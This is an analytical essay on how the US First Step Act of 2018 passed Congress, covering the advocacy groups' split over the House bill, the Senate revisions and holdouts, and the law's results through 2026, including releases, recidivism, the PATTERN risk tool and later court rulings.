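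Keith Ellison, a Minnesota Democrat and former defense lawyer, described a client with a small son. Prosecutors offered to move her crack cocaine case to state court if she informed on her boyfriend. They took her to federal court instead, and she got 60 months. Ellison said he could not ask her to stay in prison a day longer than necessary, so he would vote for the House bill. Her case also supported Nadler's argument against the bill, which might have brought her home a little earlier but would have left the law behind her sentence unchanged.

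The bill passed 360-59, and opponents would have needed 140 of the 419 votes cast to stop it. Even if every no vote had come from a Democrat, fewer than a third of House Democrats would have sided with the 108 organizations opposing the bill.

### What the final bill added, and what it left out

Senators Grassley and Durbin introduced their version in November. In a floor speech reported in RiverBender's *Durbin urges Senate colleagues to support bipartisan criminal justice reform legislation*, Durbin supported the bill he had opposed in May. It now included key sentencing reforms from the SRCA: the lower minimums for repeat drug offenders, the wider safety valve, the end of stacked gun charges and the retroactive crack provision.

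The final law left out other parts of the SRCA. The SRCA would have let judges reduce life sentences for crimes committed as juveniles once the person had served 20 years, and let some people seal or expunge nonviolent juvenile convictions. It would also have given judges a power, separate from the wider safety valve, to go below certain mandatory minimums.

The largest loss was retroactivity. Only the crack provision applied to people already sentenced. The ACLU and the Leadership Conference estimated that more than 3,000 people would stay in prison because the repeat-offender and gun provisions were not retroactive. Hopwood says that in the fall, congressional staff told reform groups that most of the sentencing changes would apply only to future cases. He had argued for retroactivity at every meeting he attended, and some of his friends in prison would have benefited, but it did not have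 enough votes.

Reformers did gain from one omission in the final bill, which left out the new mandatory minimums that the SRCA would have created, including one for interstate domestic violence that ended in a death.

The Senate also changed the prison half of the bill, and some of the changes answered the objections of May:

| Objection in May | House bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| No sentencing reform | None | Four SRCA provisions, one fully retroactive |
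| Too many exclusions | 48 categories, plus anyone deportable | 68 categories; people with a final deportation order cannot use credits |
| Unreliable risk tool | Attorney general develops it | Attorney general develops it with help from independent experts |
| Officials can block transfers | Allowed, based on conduct since conviction | Broad power to refuse eligible prisoners removed |
| Too few places outside prison | No guarantee | Bureau must provide enough |
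| Too little money | $50 million a year authorized | $75 million a year authorized |
| Credits never end custody early | Halfway house or home confinement only | Can also start supervised release up to 12 months early |

On December 17, the two organizations wrote to Senate leaders, now supporting the bill and promising to score senators on whether they voted for it (*The ACLU and the Leadership Conference Support S.756*, 2018). They expected the wider safety valve to shorten about 2,100 sentences a year and the crack provision to give more than 2,600 prisoners a chance at resentencing. They called the result modest but thought it would do more good than harm.

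In December, the ACLU and the Leadership Conference still called the risk system discriminatory and objected to the exclusions, electronic monitoring and the openings for private companies. The list of excluded convictions had grown since May. Since both groups accepted these faults in December, the lack of sentencing reform was probably their main reason for opposing the bill in May.

Once the two organizations had endorsed the bill, they also had to defend its structure against Senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and John Kennedy of Louisiana, who wanted to add more exclusions. The organizations answered that anyone who trusted the risk system should use it to determine who was safe to transfer, although they did not trust it themselves.

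### Who got sentencing reform into the bill?

In their December letter, the ACLU and the Leadership Conference wrote that the Senate had added sentencing reform "as a result of our coalition's advocacy". Jesselyn McCurdy, the ACLU lobbyist who had signed its letters, gave a fuller account in her law review article *The First Step is Actually the Next Step*. She wrote that the White House first showed that it was open to sentencing reform after Grassley, Durbin and many civil rights groups had made it "painfully clear" that they would not support a bill without it. She argued that the bill's early supporters had been willing to sacrifice sentencing reform, its most valuable part.

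Hopwood thinks the groups' refusal "likely had little impact". By his account, the White House made the decision, and Grassley had the most influence on it because he had moved judicial nominees through his committee. In August 2018, Grassley said Sessions should stay out of the debate after Grassley had helped him keep his job, according to a report from The Hill that Hopwood cites. Hopwood accepts that holding out succeeded, but only because Grassley, the Republican chairman, was holding out too. He adds that some White House officials had always planned to add sentencing reform once the bill passed the House.

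Both accounts come from people with a stake in the answer. McCurdy was defending the strategy she had helped lead. Hopwood had supported the House bill and informally advised the White House, and he cites no one there as saying that the nominations changed the decision. One way to test the accounts is to ask what would have happened if the ACLU, the Leadership Conference and their allies had endorsed the House bill in May.

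If McCurdy is right, Democratic senators would then have struggled to refuse a prison bill that the main civil rights groups supported. Enough of them might have joined the Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump would then have signed the bill, and sentencing reform would have waited for another Congress. If Hopwood is right, the outcome would have been much the same. Grassley had been pushing the SRCA since 2015, and on the day the House voted he said that any deal "must include sentencing reform" to pass the Senate. He would have had the same influence with Trump whatever the ACLU did.

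The House vote supports Hopwood's account, because the groups used their letters and scorecards against the bill and lost by 301 votes. The timing also fits, since Trump had warmed to Grassley's reforms by August.

But Grassley's power was limited, which Hopwood does not discuss, because the majority leader can bring a House bill to the Senate floor without the committee chairman's consent. Mitch McConnell could have done so if a dozen or more Democrats had been ready to vote for the House bill. Durbin would probably have resisted anyway, because he had co-written the SRCA. Less committed Democrats would have found it harder to refuse a bill that had won 360 votes in the House if the ACLU had also endorsed it. The groups' opposition probably mattered most with these Democrats, because it made refusing easier. How much it mattered is uncertain, since McConnell was reluctant to give floor time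 to any version.

So Grassley's insistence was probably essential, and the groups' insistence helped. The groups may deserve more credit for their work before 2018. In 2014, Grassley was still speaking against sentencing reform on the Senate floor, while the ACLU, the Leadership Conference and FAMM were campaigning for an earlier bill, the Smarter Sentencing Act. Hopwood says Grassley changed his mind after watching reform in the states. By the time Trump was willing to listen, Grassley and Durbin had already agreed on a text. The groups that had campaigned for such a law for years were split over the House bill, which FAMM supported.

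The opponents were wrong about what would happen if the House passed the bill. Chettiar and Grawert expected it to derail sentencing reform, and the Leadership Conference expected it to undermine the Senate's efforts. Instead, sentencing reform became law seven months later as part of the same bill. Hopwood argues that without the momentum from the House, the Senate compromise would not have happened and the act would probably have failed. If he is right, the House vote helped the groups get the sentencing reform they wanted.

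The bill's supporters were too pessimistic about the Senate, and those who treated the House bill as the most Congress would accept asked for too little. In July 2018, Hopwood expected some sentencing additions but wrote that retroactive ones had "no chance of passing this year". Five months later, Congress made the crack provision retroactive.

Supporters got a bill moving and opponents helped win concessions, but nothing suggests that they planned this together. Reason reported an open split in a coalition that had, at least in public, cooperated for years.

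### Hopwood's five tests for a compromise

After the act passed, Hopwood set out five questions he asks before supporting a reform bill:

1. Does it increase fairness and public safety while relying less on prison?
2. Does it reduce racial disparities?
3. Do the people it directly affects support it?
4. Is there a realistic chance of passing something better in the near future?
5. Will it lead to further reform?

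Hopwood concluded that the final act met all of his criteria. He did not score the House bill separately, but the same criteria help explain why the ACLU could reasonably oppose that bill and support the final act.

| Test | House bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, safety, less prison | Modest gain, with sentencing laws unchanged | Larger gain, mostly for future defendants |
| Racial disparities | Doubtful | Mixed, but better than the House bill |
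| Support from people affected | Probably yes, though their organizations split | Probably yes, with less support among people the cuts did not reach |
| Better bill within reach | Yes | Probably not |
| Further reform | Disputed, but it led to the final act | Likely, in Hopwood's view |

Hopwood is a little generous to the final act on race. He cites Sentencing Commission figures showing that Black people made up 89.1 percent of those the crack provision would reach and 48.5 percent of those who would benefit from the wider safety valve. But he concedes that excluding people with deportation orders would probably hurt Hispanic prisoners, and that nobody could yet predict the overall racial effect of the credits. The House bill had similar problems and lacked both of the sentencing provisions that would help so many Black defendants.

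JustLeadershipUSA still opposed the bill in November because it thought the credits would expand electronic monitoring. Hopwood answered that the federal system already used home confinement, and that moving people out of prison was more urgent than ending supervision. He gives great weight to the views of people in prison and cites FAMM's email contact with 35,000 of them. He says the few prisoners who opposed the act mostly objected that its sentencing cuts would not apply to them.

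Hopwood expected the act to encourage states to pass similar reforms. He reported that Florida, Tennessee, Kentucky, Alabama and Illinois had already asked reformers about using it as a model.

The two bills differ most clearly on the fourth test. By May the SRCA had cleared the Senate committee, whose Republican chairman was refusing to settle for less. A better bill was within reach, so the groups had good reason not to accept the House bill as the final law. By mid-December the Congress had about two weeks left, and rejecting the second bill would have meant starting again with McConnell still in charge of the Senate. Hopwood says the groups that still opposed it could not name a better bill with a realistic chance of passing soon.

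His tests treat support as a single decision, but a bill goes through several votes. In May, representatives were deciding whether to send the bill to the Senate, where Grassley was demanding more. David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, spoke strongly for the bill while urging his colleagues to keep working on sentencing. Advocacy groups could likewise have supported the bill in the House and held out in the Senate. But they would have risked weakening their position, because senators who wanted a prison-only bill could have cited their endorsement against them.

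## How did the bill get through a divided Republican Senate?

The combined bill probably already had the votes to pass when Chuck Grassley introduced it on November 15, 2018, the day after Trump endorsed it. All 49 Democrats and independents in the Senate eventually voted for it, so it needed only 11 Republicans to reach 60. But Majority Leader Mitch McConnell wouldn't schedule a vote on a bill that split his party. Supporters therefore spent the next four weeks recruiting Republicans they didn't need for passage, and barred more prisoners from the new time credits to win them over.

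### What McConnell wanted first

In early December, McConnell said at a Wall Street Journal event that the Senate might run out of time for the bill, which he called "extremely divisive" among Senate Republicans, according to Townhall. The division probably worried him more than the schedule, which he controlled. He owed his position as leader to Republican senators, and a vote would force many of them to side against either Trump or the sheriffs who opposed the bill. Grassley recalled that at a Republican meeting three or four weeks before the final vote, more of his colleagues opposed the bill than supported it.

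In a speech on December 18, Grassley said supporters had to show they had 60 votes, more Republicans, endorsements from outside Congress, a House ready to pass the Senate's text and a president ready to sign it (Congressional Record, *Save Our Seas Act of 2017*, 2018). They also needed time on the calendar, so Republicans on the Judiciary Committee gave up hours set aside for confirming judges, *Time* reported.

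The sponsors took care to make the bill's support look bipartisan. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Supporters of the First Step Act (S.3649)* (2018) lists 38 senators, strictly alternating between a Republican and a Democrat or independent. The order suggests that Democrats could sign on only as fast as Republicans did, so that no one could call it a Democratic bill.

On December 10, Jared Kushner and Van Jones went through McConnell's list and counted more than 80 votes for the bill. McConnell still hadn't agreed to hold a vote, and some senior senators had been calling the bill dead until the next Congress, according to Politico's *House Clears Trump-Backed Criminal Justice Reform*. Kushner and other White House aides appealed to him again, arguing that a vote would show that loud critics like Tom Cotton did not run the Republican conference. The next day McConnell announced a vote, "at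 the request of the president and following improvements to the legislation". Both reasons are plausible, since Trump had pressed him repeatedly and several conservatives had just agreed to support the bill in return for changes to the text.

McConnell then used a procedural shortcut. The Senate had passed S. 756, the ocean debris bill, in 2017, and the House had sent it back with changes in July 2018. He offered the First Step Act as the Senate's reply to those changes. Opponents of a new bill can usually prolong debate twice, first on whether to take it up and then on the bill itself, but the Senate can take up a returned bill without the first debate. The House could then complete passage in a single vote. Saving days was important because John Kennedy of Louisiana had said he would refuse the unanimous consent needed for an immediate vote. On December 17, more than 80 senators voted to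 limit debate.

### Where the political cover came from

A Republican who voted yes might have to defend that vote if someone released under the bill committed a crime. Police endorsements were the most direct defense. Senator Ben Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, said the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest police union, had never before supported a criminal justice reform bill. The International Association of Chiefs of Police (2018) and the National District Attorneys Association (2018) also wrote to Trump supporting the bill just before he endorsed it.

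The police union bargained hard. In a statement reprinted in the Congressional Record (2018), it said it had gotten armed offenders and fentanyl traffickers excluded from the credits. It had also worked with allies in Congress to keep the sentencing cuts, apart from the crack provision, from applying to people already in prison. Those prisoners were left with longer sentences partly to secure the union's endorsement, although according to Hopwood, retroactive cuts lacked the votes anyway.

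Conservative groups eased a different fear, that a yes vote would bring attacks from the right. ALEC Action's *Members of the U.S. Senate* (2018), a letter of November 20, cited Trump's support first, then that of the police union, with its 330,000 members, and the prosecutors' association. FreedomWorks and Heritage Action, which rate legislators on how conservative their votes are, also endorsed the bill. So did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and the national associations of restaurants and retailers. These business groups could speak to business-minded Republicans on behalf of employers, some of whom would be hiring former prisoners.

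The National Sheriffs' Association opposed the bill, so supporters found sheriffs who disagreed with it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Sheriffs from Across Country Endorse First Step Act* announced a letter of support from 56 sheriffs in 34 states. They were a small share of the country's roughly 3,000 sheriffs, but the letter let a senator say that sheriffs were divided. In late November and early December, advocates also published op-eds and held events in several senators' home states at the same time. Hopwood wrote on Santos's website that some of them did so purely to give those senators political cover.

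Both sides exaggerated police support for their position. According to Dick Durbin, on the day of the vote Kennedy displayed a chart suggesting that no national law enforcement group supported the bill. Durbin answered with a list of "Law Enforcement, Corrections & Government" supporters that included the police union, the police chiefs and the prison officers' union, but also the criminal defense lawyers' association, the Chamber of Commerce and the Veterans of Foreign Wars.

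### What the holdouts got, and what it cost prisoners

Three large law enforcement groups held out for further changes: the National Sheriffs' Association, the Major County Sheriffs of America and the Major Cities Chiefs Association. In a letter of November 15, which the National Sheriffs' Association posted as *NSA, MCSA, and MCCA Oppose FIRST STEP Act* (2018), they called the bill "a social experiment with the safety of our communities" and made five main demands. The sponsors responded to these demands in a revision of December 12, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Summary of Revised First Step Act* (2018) describes.

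| Demand | Response by December 12 |
|---|---|
| No time credits for anyone who used or carried a gun in a violent or drug trafficking crime | Accepted |
| No credits for fentanyl or heroin traffickers | Accepted for fentanyl; for heroin, only for organizers, leaders, managers and supervisors |
| No use of credits for supervised release | Rejected, but with a 12-month cap and only for minimum- and low-risk prisoners |
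| No credits for a wider group of sex offenders | Accepted |
| A narrower safety valve | Four-point limit kept; judges lost an added power to overlook criminal history |

The day before the revision came out, the three groups thanked the drafters for some of these changes but still called the bill "a threat to the safety of law enforcement" in a letter posted by the Major Cities Chiefs Association (2018). They attached a list of crimes that the draft had failed to exclude, including drive-by shootings, armed bank robbery and genocide.

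The broadest changes concerned guns and fentanyl. The November text barred people from earning time credits if they had fired or brandished a gun, or if they were repeat offenders who had possessed one, according to a summary by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2018). It barred fentanyl traffickers only if they led or supervised others, a group that the sheriffs and chiefs said was less than 10 percent of federal fentanyl traffickers. Under the revised bill, a first offender who carried a gun to drug deals, as Weldon Angelos did, would get a much shorter sentence but no time credits.

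Losing the credits can mean years more in prison. Someone who spends six years in approved programs earns about two years of credit at the basic rate, and can spend those two years at home or in a halfway house if their risk score is low enough. An excluded prisoner can take the same programs but serves the two years in prison.

Individual senators also got changes to the bill. Free Beacon's *With Vote Approaching, Authors Revise FIRST STEP* reported that Steve Daines, whose state of Montana had a methamphetamine crisis, prompted the exclusion of high-level methamphetamine dealers. David Perdue of Georgia, who had opposed the SRCA, came out in favor of the bill after the sponsors agreed to drop the provision giving judges more power over criminal history.

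Ted Cruz of Texas had also opposed the SRCA. In *Sen. Cruz Releases Statement on His Support for a Revised Version*, he said he favored shorter minimum sentences for nonviolent drug offenders but not early release for violent ones. He gave the sponsors a list of crimes to exclude, and they accepted between six and ten of them (Durbin gave different counts). Cruz then became a cosponsor.

But the revised text omitted some of the crimes he wanted excluded. According to the Congressional Record, Durbin told the Senate that Cotton and the Republican leadership had objected when the sponsors tried to add them by unanimous consent. Kennedy blocked a second attempt on December 18, saying he objected only to an attached clause that extended the life of a committee of outside experts on the risk system. That evening McConnell called up a version without the clause, and the Senate adopted it by voice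 vote. It added carjacking, drive-by shootings and the destruction of aircraft and motor vehicles to the list of excluded crimes, and clarified that religious groups could run prison programs.

### The public safety case against the bill

Cotton's best argument was that the sponsors had promised to keep violent felons and sex offenders from leaving prison early, but the text did not fully do so. His main example was the federal crime of coercing a minor into sexual activity, which prosecutors often use against attempted child molesters. People convicted of it could still use the credits. Cotton also said that federal prisons held more than 15,000 sex offenders and that the Bureau of Prisons rated 72 percent of them low risk. Grassley replied that the bill's risk system would keep dangerous people from benefiting. The 72 percent figure is a good reason to doubt that a risk score alone would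 do this, but the bill also excluded many sex crimes by name.

Kennedy's objection was more philosophical. Citing C. S. Lewis, Kant and Augustine, he said that justice meant giving people what they deserved, and that rehabilitation was useful but secondary. If sentences were unjust, he argued, Congress should debate and change them. Letting prison officials decide who left early was "like putting paint on rotten wood". His objection would have fitted the House bill better, since the Senate's version changed sentencing laws.

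In *'First Step Act' Criticized by Black Conservatives as Harmful to Minority Communities* (2018), Project 21, a network of Black conservatives, argued that mandatory minimums had helped reduce crime by keeping offenders off the street. It warned that people released early would tend to return to poor and minority neighborhoods, where residents would suffer most from any new crimes. Supporters of the bill pointed to Texas, where crime and imprisonment had fallen together, but that doesn't show whether the particular people released under a federal law would reoffend.

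### The Cotton-Kennedy amendments

Cotton and Kennedy offered an amendment in three parts, which the Senate voted on separately. One part would have required the Bureau of Prisons to notify victims before a prisoner's early transfer and consider their statements. Another would have required it to publish data on rearrests. The third would have barred more people from the credits. *Cotton-Kennedy Amendments to the First Step Act*, from Cotton's office, lists seven specific crimes, such as assaulting a law enforcement officer, plus all other federal sex felonies and violent felonies. Associations of federal prosecutors, federal officers and police unions backed all three parts.

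Existing law already let victims ask for notice. Durbin said about 160,000 had declined it over the previous five years, and the amendment would have overridden their choice. Crime Survivors for Safety and Justice, a large victims' organization, opposed the amendment for that reason, though two smaller victims' groups supported it.

The widest exclusion covered any crime with a sentence of more than a year that involved force, or a substantial risk of force, against people or property. Durbin said the Sentencing Commission put the number excluded at 30,000 or more, about one federal prisoner in six. Cotton cited the same commission for his claim that 62 percent of prisoners would remain eligible. FreedomWorks' *The Senate Must Reject Poison Pill Amendments to the First Step Act* exaggerated when it warned that the exclusion could cover "virtually any offender".

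The bill's supporters suspected that the real purpose of the proposed changes was to drive Democrats away. On December 17 the American Conservative Union (2018) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that the changes would upset a "delicate balance" between the parties and the two chambers. The signers included Mark Holden, Grover Norquist, Jessica Jackson, Kevin Ring, Van Jones and an officer of Jones's old adversary, Americans for Prosperity. The signers wrongly claimed that using credits would not change the date a prisoner left custody, a point that mattered to the other side. The revised bill let prisoners start supervised release up to a year early, so Cotton's phrase "early release" was partly accurate.

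The ACLU and the Leadership Conference went further and opposed every amendment. In *The ACLU and The Leadership Conference Urge Senators to Vote NO*, they said they would have to reconsider their support for the bill if the Cotton-Kennedy changes passed. They promised to score the votes, and so did FreedomWorks in its *Key Vote Alert on the Cotton-Kennedy Amendment to the First Step Act*. Voting against the Cotton-Kennedy changes would therefore help a senator's ratings from both the left and the right. The Cruz amendment still passed, but by a voice vote, which left no record of individual votes to score.

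Critics had good reason to suspect that Cotton and Kennedy's amendments were "poison pills" meant to sink the bill. Kennedy said he would vote against the bill even as he offered to improve it, and Cotton said the changes would do little to fix its main problem. But legislators who expect a bill to pass over their objections can still sincerely want it to do less harm. Cotton dismissed "poison pill" as a slogan used in place of an argument, and many senators who wanted the bill to pass agreed with him on the exclusions.

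The Senate rejected the first two parts 32-67 and 33-66, and the exclusions 37-62. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2018) shows that Republicans favored the exclusions 36 to 14. Even the bill's Republican cosponsors split nine to nine, with Lindsey Graham absent. The exclusions failed because Grassley and 13 other Republicans joined all but one of the Democrats and independents in voting no. If 13 of those 14 Republicans had switched, the exclusions would have passed and the ACLU might have withdrawn its support.

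McConnell voted for all three parts of the defeated amendment and then for the bill. In all, 24 Republicans voted for the longer list of exclusions and then for the bill without it. The amendment gave them some political cover, since they could tell voters they had tried to keep violent offenders from leaving prison early.

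## What did the law deliver, and did the coalition last?

The First Step Act has let tens of thousands of people leave federal prison earlier than the old law allowed. Most of them left after January 2022, because the Bureau of Prisons took three years to start applying the new time credits. Congress has passed one more prison reform since 2018 but has not cut federal sentences again.

### How many people left prison early

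The Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act* page listed a running total of 63,520 "First Step Act Releases" in late July 2026. By December the widely quoted total was more than 68,000, which fits the recent pace of about 1,300 a month. The table draws on that page, an earlier copy of it, the Bureau's fifth-anniversary statement (2023) and a July 2019 Department of Justice summary.

| Route | July 2019 | December 2023 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
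|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First Step Act Releases" | About 3,100, from good-time credit alone | 26,621 | 50,109 | 63,520 |
| Crack sentence reductions | 1,691 | Nearly 4,000 | 4,162 | 4,166 |
| Compassionate releases and similar reductions | 51 | More than 4,600 | 4,859 | 4,984 |
| Older prisoners approved for home confinement | 201 | Nearly 1,250 | 1,246 | 1,246 |

The Bureau's page doesn't define a release. Its total can't include everyone who left early under any part of the act, because the Justice Department had counted about 30,000 such people by early 2023, according to The Sentencing Project (2023), and the Bureau's total was still lower at the end of that year. It probably counts people whose time credits moved up their release date, some by a year and others by a few weeks. All but a few would have gone home eventually. About 42,000 people left federal prison in 2024, according to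 *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. At the current pace, First Step Act releases equal more than a third of that number each year.

The crack provision helped more people than its supporters predicted. The ACLU and the Leadership Conference expected it to give just over 2,600 prisoners a chance at resentencing, but courts have shortened 4,166 sentences. The resentencing is almost finished, with only four reductions between September 2025 and July 2026.

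Compassionate release grew even faster. There were 34 cases in all of 2018, and there have been almost 5,000 since the act let prisoners go to court themselves. Many came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when sick and elderly prisoners argued that an infection could kill them. The total has risen by fewer than 400 since December 2023.

It is harder to show that the act shrank the prison population. The count fell from 181,698 in 2018 to roughly 155,000 in GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026), but it had already dropped to 151,646 in January 2021, before the time credits began, largely because the pandemic slowed the courts and led the Bureau to send some prisoners home. When the Bureau started applying credits in January 2022, the population fell by nearly 3 percent in two weeks, according to NCJA's *Federal Prison Population Rising Again After Time Credits Reform*. It has risen slightly since then.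 The credits may have kept it from rising further as the courts reopened, but the totals alone can't show whether they did.

### Do people released under the act reoffend less?

The Sentencing Project reported that about 12 percent of people released early under the act had been arrested again or returned to prison by early 2023, compared with 45 percent of people leaving federal prison in general. Supporters often cite this comparison, but it can't show whether the law changed anyone's behavior.

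One reason is that the act mostly favors people who were unlikely to reoffend anyway. Suppose a prison releases 100 low-risk people, of whom 10 will be rearrested, and 100 high-risk people, of whom 60 will be. The overall rate is 35 percent. If a new law lets only the low-risk group leave early, the rate among its beneficiaries will be 10 percent, even if the law doesn't change anyone's behavior. Another reason is that the 45 percent rate counts arrests over three years, while many of the people covered by the 12 percent rate had been free for a year or less.

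Avinash Bhati tried to correct for both problems in a 2023 analysis for the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan research group. Bhati estimated that 19.8 percent of people with similar risk scores who were released before the act had reoffended over a similar period, compared with 12.4 percent of people released under it. This is much better evidence than the raw comparison, but Bhati worked from published totals rather than individual records. People with the same risk level can still differ in other ways, especially since the act excludes so many kinds of conviction. The pandemic may also have reduced arrests.

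An earlier reform allows a cleaner comparison. In 2014 the Sentencing Commission studied prisoners released early because of a 2007 cut in the crack sentencing guidelines, and compared them with similar people who had served their full terms just before the change. Over five years, 43.3 percent of those released early reoffended, compared with 47.8 percent of those who served full terms, a difference that could be due to chance. Shorter sentences did not seem to make people more likely to reoffend. This supports the First Step Act's sentencing cuts, even if the act's programs turn out to do little.

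There is little evidence yet that the programs do much to reduce reoffending. By September 2025 the Bureau had finished evaluating two of its 48 programs. One was anger management. Among people who returned to prison, those who had completed it had stayed out for a year and eight months on average, three months longer than those who had not. The evaluators did not report whether the difference was statistically significant.

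GAO also found that prisoners can earn time credits without attending any program or activity. They need only be in "earning status", which mainly requires completing some questionnaires about their needs and not turning down recommended programs. From 2022 through 2024, more than 23 percent of the prisoners GAO studied completed no program or activity. The rule protects prisoners from program shortages they didn't cause. Of the 16 prisoners whose files GAO read, 10 had waited more than two years for at least one program. But the rule also makes the credits work much like good-time credit, although Congress had described them as a reward for rehabilitation.

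Better evidence may come slowly. GAO reported that too little time had passed for the Justice Department to calculate recidivism rates under the act. The department's duty to report annually to Congress expired in 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by March 2026, according to the status page for GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026).

### Money, halfway houses and risk scores

The act authorized $75 million a year, but Trump's first budget proposal after signing it explicitly set aside only $14 million. The Justice Department then took $75 million from existing funds for 2019, according to a department announcement reposted by AllOnGeorgia. Money later became much less of a problem, with Congress directing at least $409 million to the act's programs in 2024. The Justice Department has requested about the same for 2027.

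The Bureau of Prisons was slow to decide how prisoners would earn credits. Its 2020 draft rule would have required eight hours of programs for each day counted toward credits. The final rule dropped that requirement. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces New Rule Implementing Federal Time Credits Program*, the first to benefit would be people within 12 months of release whose credits already exceeded the time they had left.

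Prisoners then faced the shortage of halfway houses that the ACLU and the Leadership Conference had warned about in May 2018. GAO examined 29,934 people whose credits had qualified them for a transfer between the end of March and the end of December 2024. For 21,190 of them, or 71 percent, the Bureau failed to apply all their credits. Some faced other obstacles, such as being wanted in custody by another jurisdiction, but Bureau officials named lack of space as one cause. The Bureau generally did apply all credits toward supervised release, which doesn't require a bed.

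The final act required the Bureau to provide enough places in halfway houses and home confinement. The share of prisoners in either grew from 5.2 percent in September 2018 to about 8 percent in May 2025, but the Bureau doesn't know how many people are still in prison after they could have moved. It also paid halfway houses late about 70 percent of the time in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and one operator told GAO that this had made some halfway houses reluctant to bid for new contracts. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), from a watchdog website, estimates that unused credits cost taxpayers about $93 million a year. The range is $8 million to $313 million, so the estimate supports little more than the claim that prison costs more than home confinement.

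The risk tool has also confirmed some of the opponents' fears. The Justice Department introduced it in 2019 as PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). It scores people on 15 factors, 11 of which can change over time, such as misconduct in prison. Researchers for the department reported in August 2024 that PATTERN overpredicted rearrest for Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, and underpredicted it for Native Americans. The error for Black men and women had grown since the previous version. These errors can reduce people's time at home, because prisoners rated medium or high risk earn credits more slowly and need a warden's approval to use them.

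Hopwood defended the tool in 2018 partly because researchers could check an algorithm for bias and correct it. Researchers have checked the tool every year, as the act requires, and have not found a good correction. The department is considering predicting new convictions instead of arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol, but it doesn't yet know whether it can get the data.

### Prosecutors and the Supreme Court

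While Trump was celebrating the people his law had freed, his Justice Department was opposing some of the releases. Many crack defendants had pleaded guilty to an amount such as 50 grams, which once triggered a ten-year minimum. Prosecutors argued that judges should look at the larger amounts mentioned elsewhere in court records, which could exceed even the new 280-gram threshold. Most appeals courts rejected this argument. In some cases, prosecutors asked courts to reimprison people who had already gone home.

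The Supreme Court has since narrowed the act more often than it has widened it. In *Terry v. United States* (2021), it held unanimously that the crack provision did not cover people convicted of the smallest amounts, because the 2010 law had not changed their penalties. Tarahrick Terry, who had about four grams, could not seek a shorter sentence, though people convicted of dealing more than ten times as much could. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Court held that any one of three kinds of criminal record disqualifies a defendant from the safety valve. Defense lawyers had argued that only people with all three were barred. In *Concepcion v. United States* (2022), by contrast, the Court let judges in crack cases consider later changes in the law and in the prisoner's life.

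*Rutherford v. United States*, the May 2026 decision on compassionate release, affects fewer people but may send some back to prison. In 2023 the Sentencing Commission had told judges they could sometimes consider a change in the law when a prisoner had served at least ten years of an unusually long sentence. Judges freed dozens of people after weighing such changes along with other factors. About a dozen could now return to prison, according to FAMM in ABC News' *A freed man faces life back in prison* (2026). One is Patrick Dewayne Smith, who served 13 years for a nonviolent drug offense, left prison in 2024 and works two jobs in Tennessee. He could be imprisoned for the rest of his life. Another is Richard Daniel, whose case Reason describes in *He served 22 years of a 60-year sentence and rebuilt his life* (2026).

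Reformers had given up retroactivity in the 2018 bargain because they lacked the votes, and some hoped to win it later. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion treated the omission as "Congress's deliberate decision" and as a reason to rule against these prisoners, so only Congress or a president's clemency can now help most of them.

### The second step that never came

Within four months, leaders of both parties announced follow-ups to the First Step Act, but neither became law. On March 7, 2019, Senator Cory Booker introduced the Next Step Act, which would have cut mandatory minimums further. On April 1, Trump promised a Second Step Act to help former prisoners find work, along with an $88 million request for reentry programs. The disagreement was the same as in May 2018, with Democrats asking for shorter sentences and the White House offering help after release.

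Murders rose by nearly 30 percent in 2020, the largest one-year increase the FBI had recorded, and it became riskier for a Republican to vote for shorter sentences. The First Step Act can't have caused much of the increase, since it had released only several thousand people early by then and murder rose in almost every part of the country. In February 2020, Trump ran a Super Bowl ad about freeing Alice Johnson, but by the summer he was campaigning on law and order.

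The coalition's best chance at a second sentencing law was the EQUAL Act, which would have ended the remaining 18-to-1 sentencing gap between crack and powder cocaine, including for people already in prison. The House passed it 361-66 in September 2021. Eleven Senate Republicans cosponsored it, enough to reach 60 votes with the 50 Democrats. Even the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which had fought the First Step Act to the end, supported it.

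The bill to punish crack and powder cocaine offenses equally never got a Senate vote. Chuck Grassley, whose support had been indispensable in 2018, thought equal treatment went too far and proposed a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Democrats controlled the Senate calendar, but their leaders worried that Republicans would use the debate to force awkward votes on crime before the 2022 midterms. That December, negotiators were close to adding a compromise to a year-end spending bill when Attorney General Merrick Garland told prosecutors to charge crack cases as if the drug were powder. Grassley said Garland had jeopardized the deal by taking lawmaking into his own hands, and Congress left the compromise out of the spending bill.

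Grassley and Dick Durbin also failed to get a less ambitious bill through Congress. Their First Step Implementation Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in 2021, would have let judges apply the 2018 drug and gun provisions to people sentenced earlier. It would have given many of the people affected by *Rutherford* another route to a shorter sentence.

### Oversight, attacks and Trump's return

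Prison reform fared better than sentencing reform. The Federal Prison Oversight Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, requires the Justice Department's inspector general to inspect federal prisons and creates an ombudsman to take complaints from prisoners, families and staff. The House passed it 392-2, and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote. Abuse and understaffing in federal prisons worried guards as well as prisoners, and the bill did not shorten anyone's sentence.

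By then some Republicans were running against the First Step Act. In May 2023 Florida governor Ron DeSantis, a presidential candidate, called it "basically a jailbreak bill" and promised to seek its repeal, though he had voted for the House version in 2018. The Kochs' political network broke with Trump that year and endorsed Nikki Haley for the Republican nomination. FreedomWorks, a founding member of the Coalition for Public Safety, closed in May 2024. Its leaders said the rise of Trump's populism had split its supporters from its libertarian staff. Many of the conservative groups that gave senators political cover in 2018 had less influence in the party by 2024.

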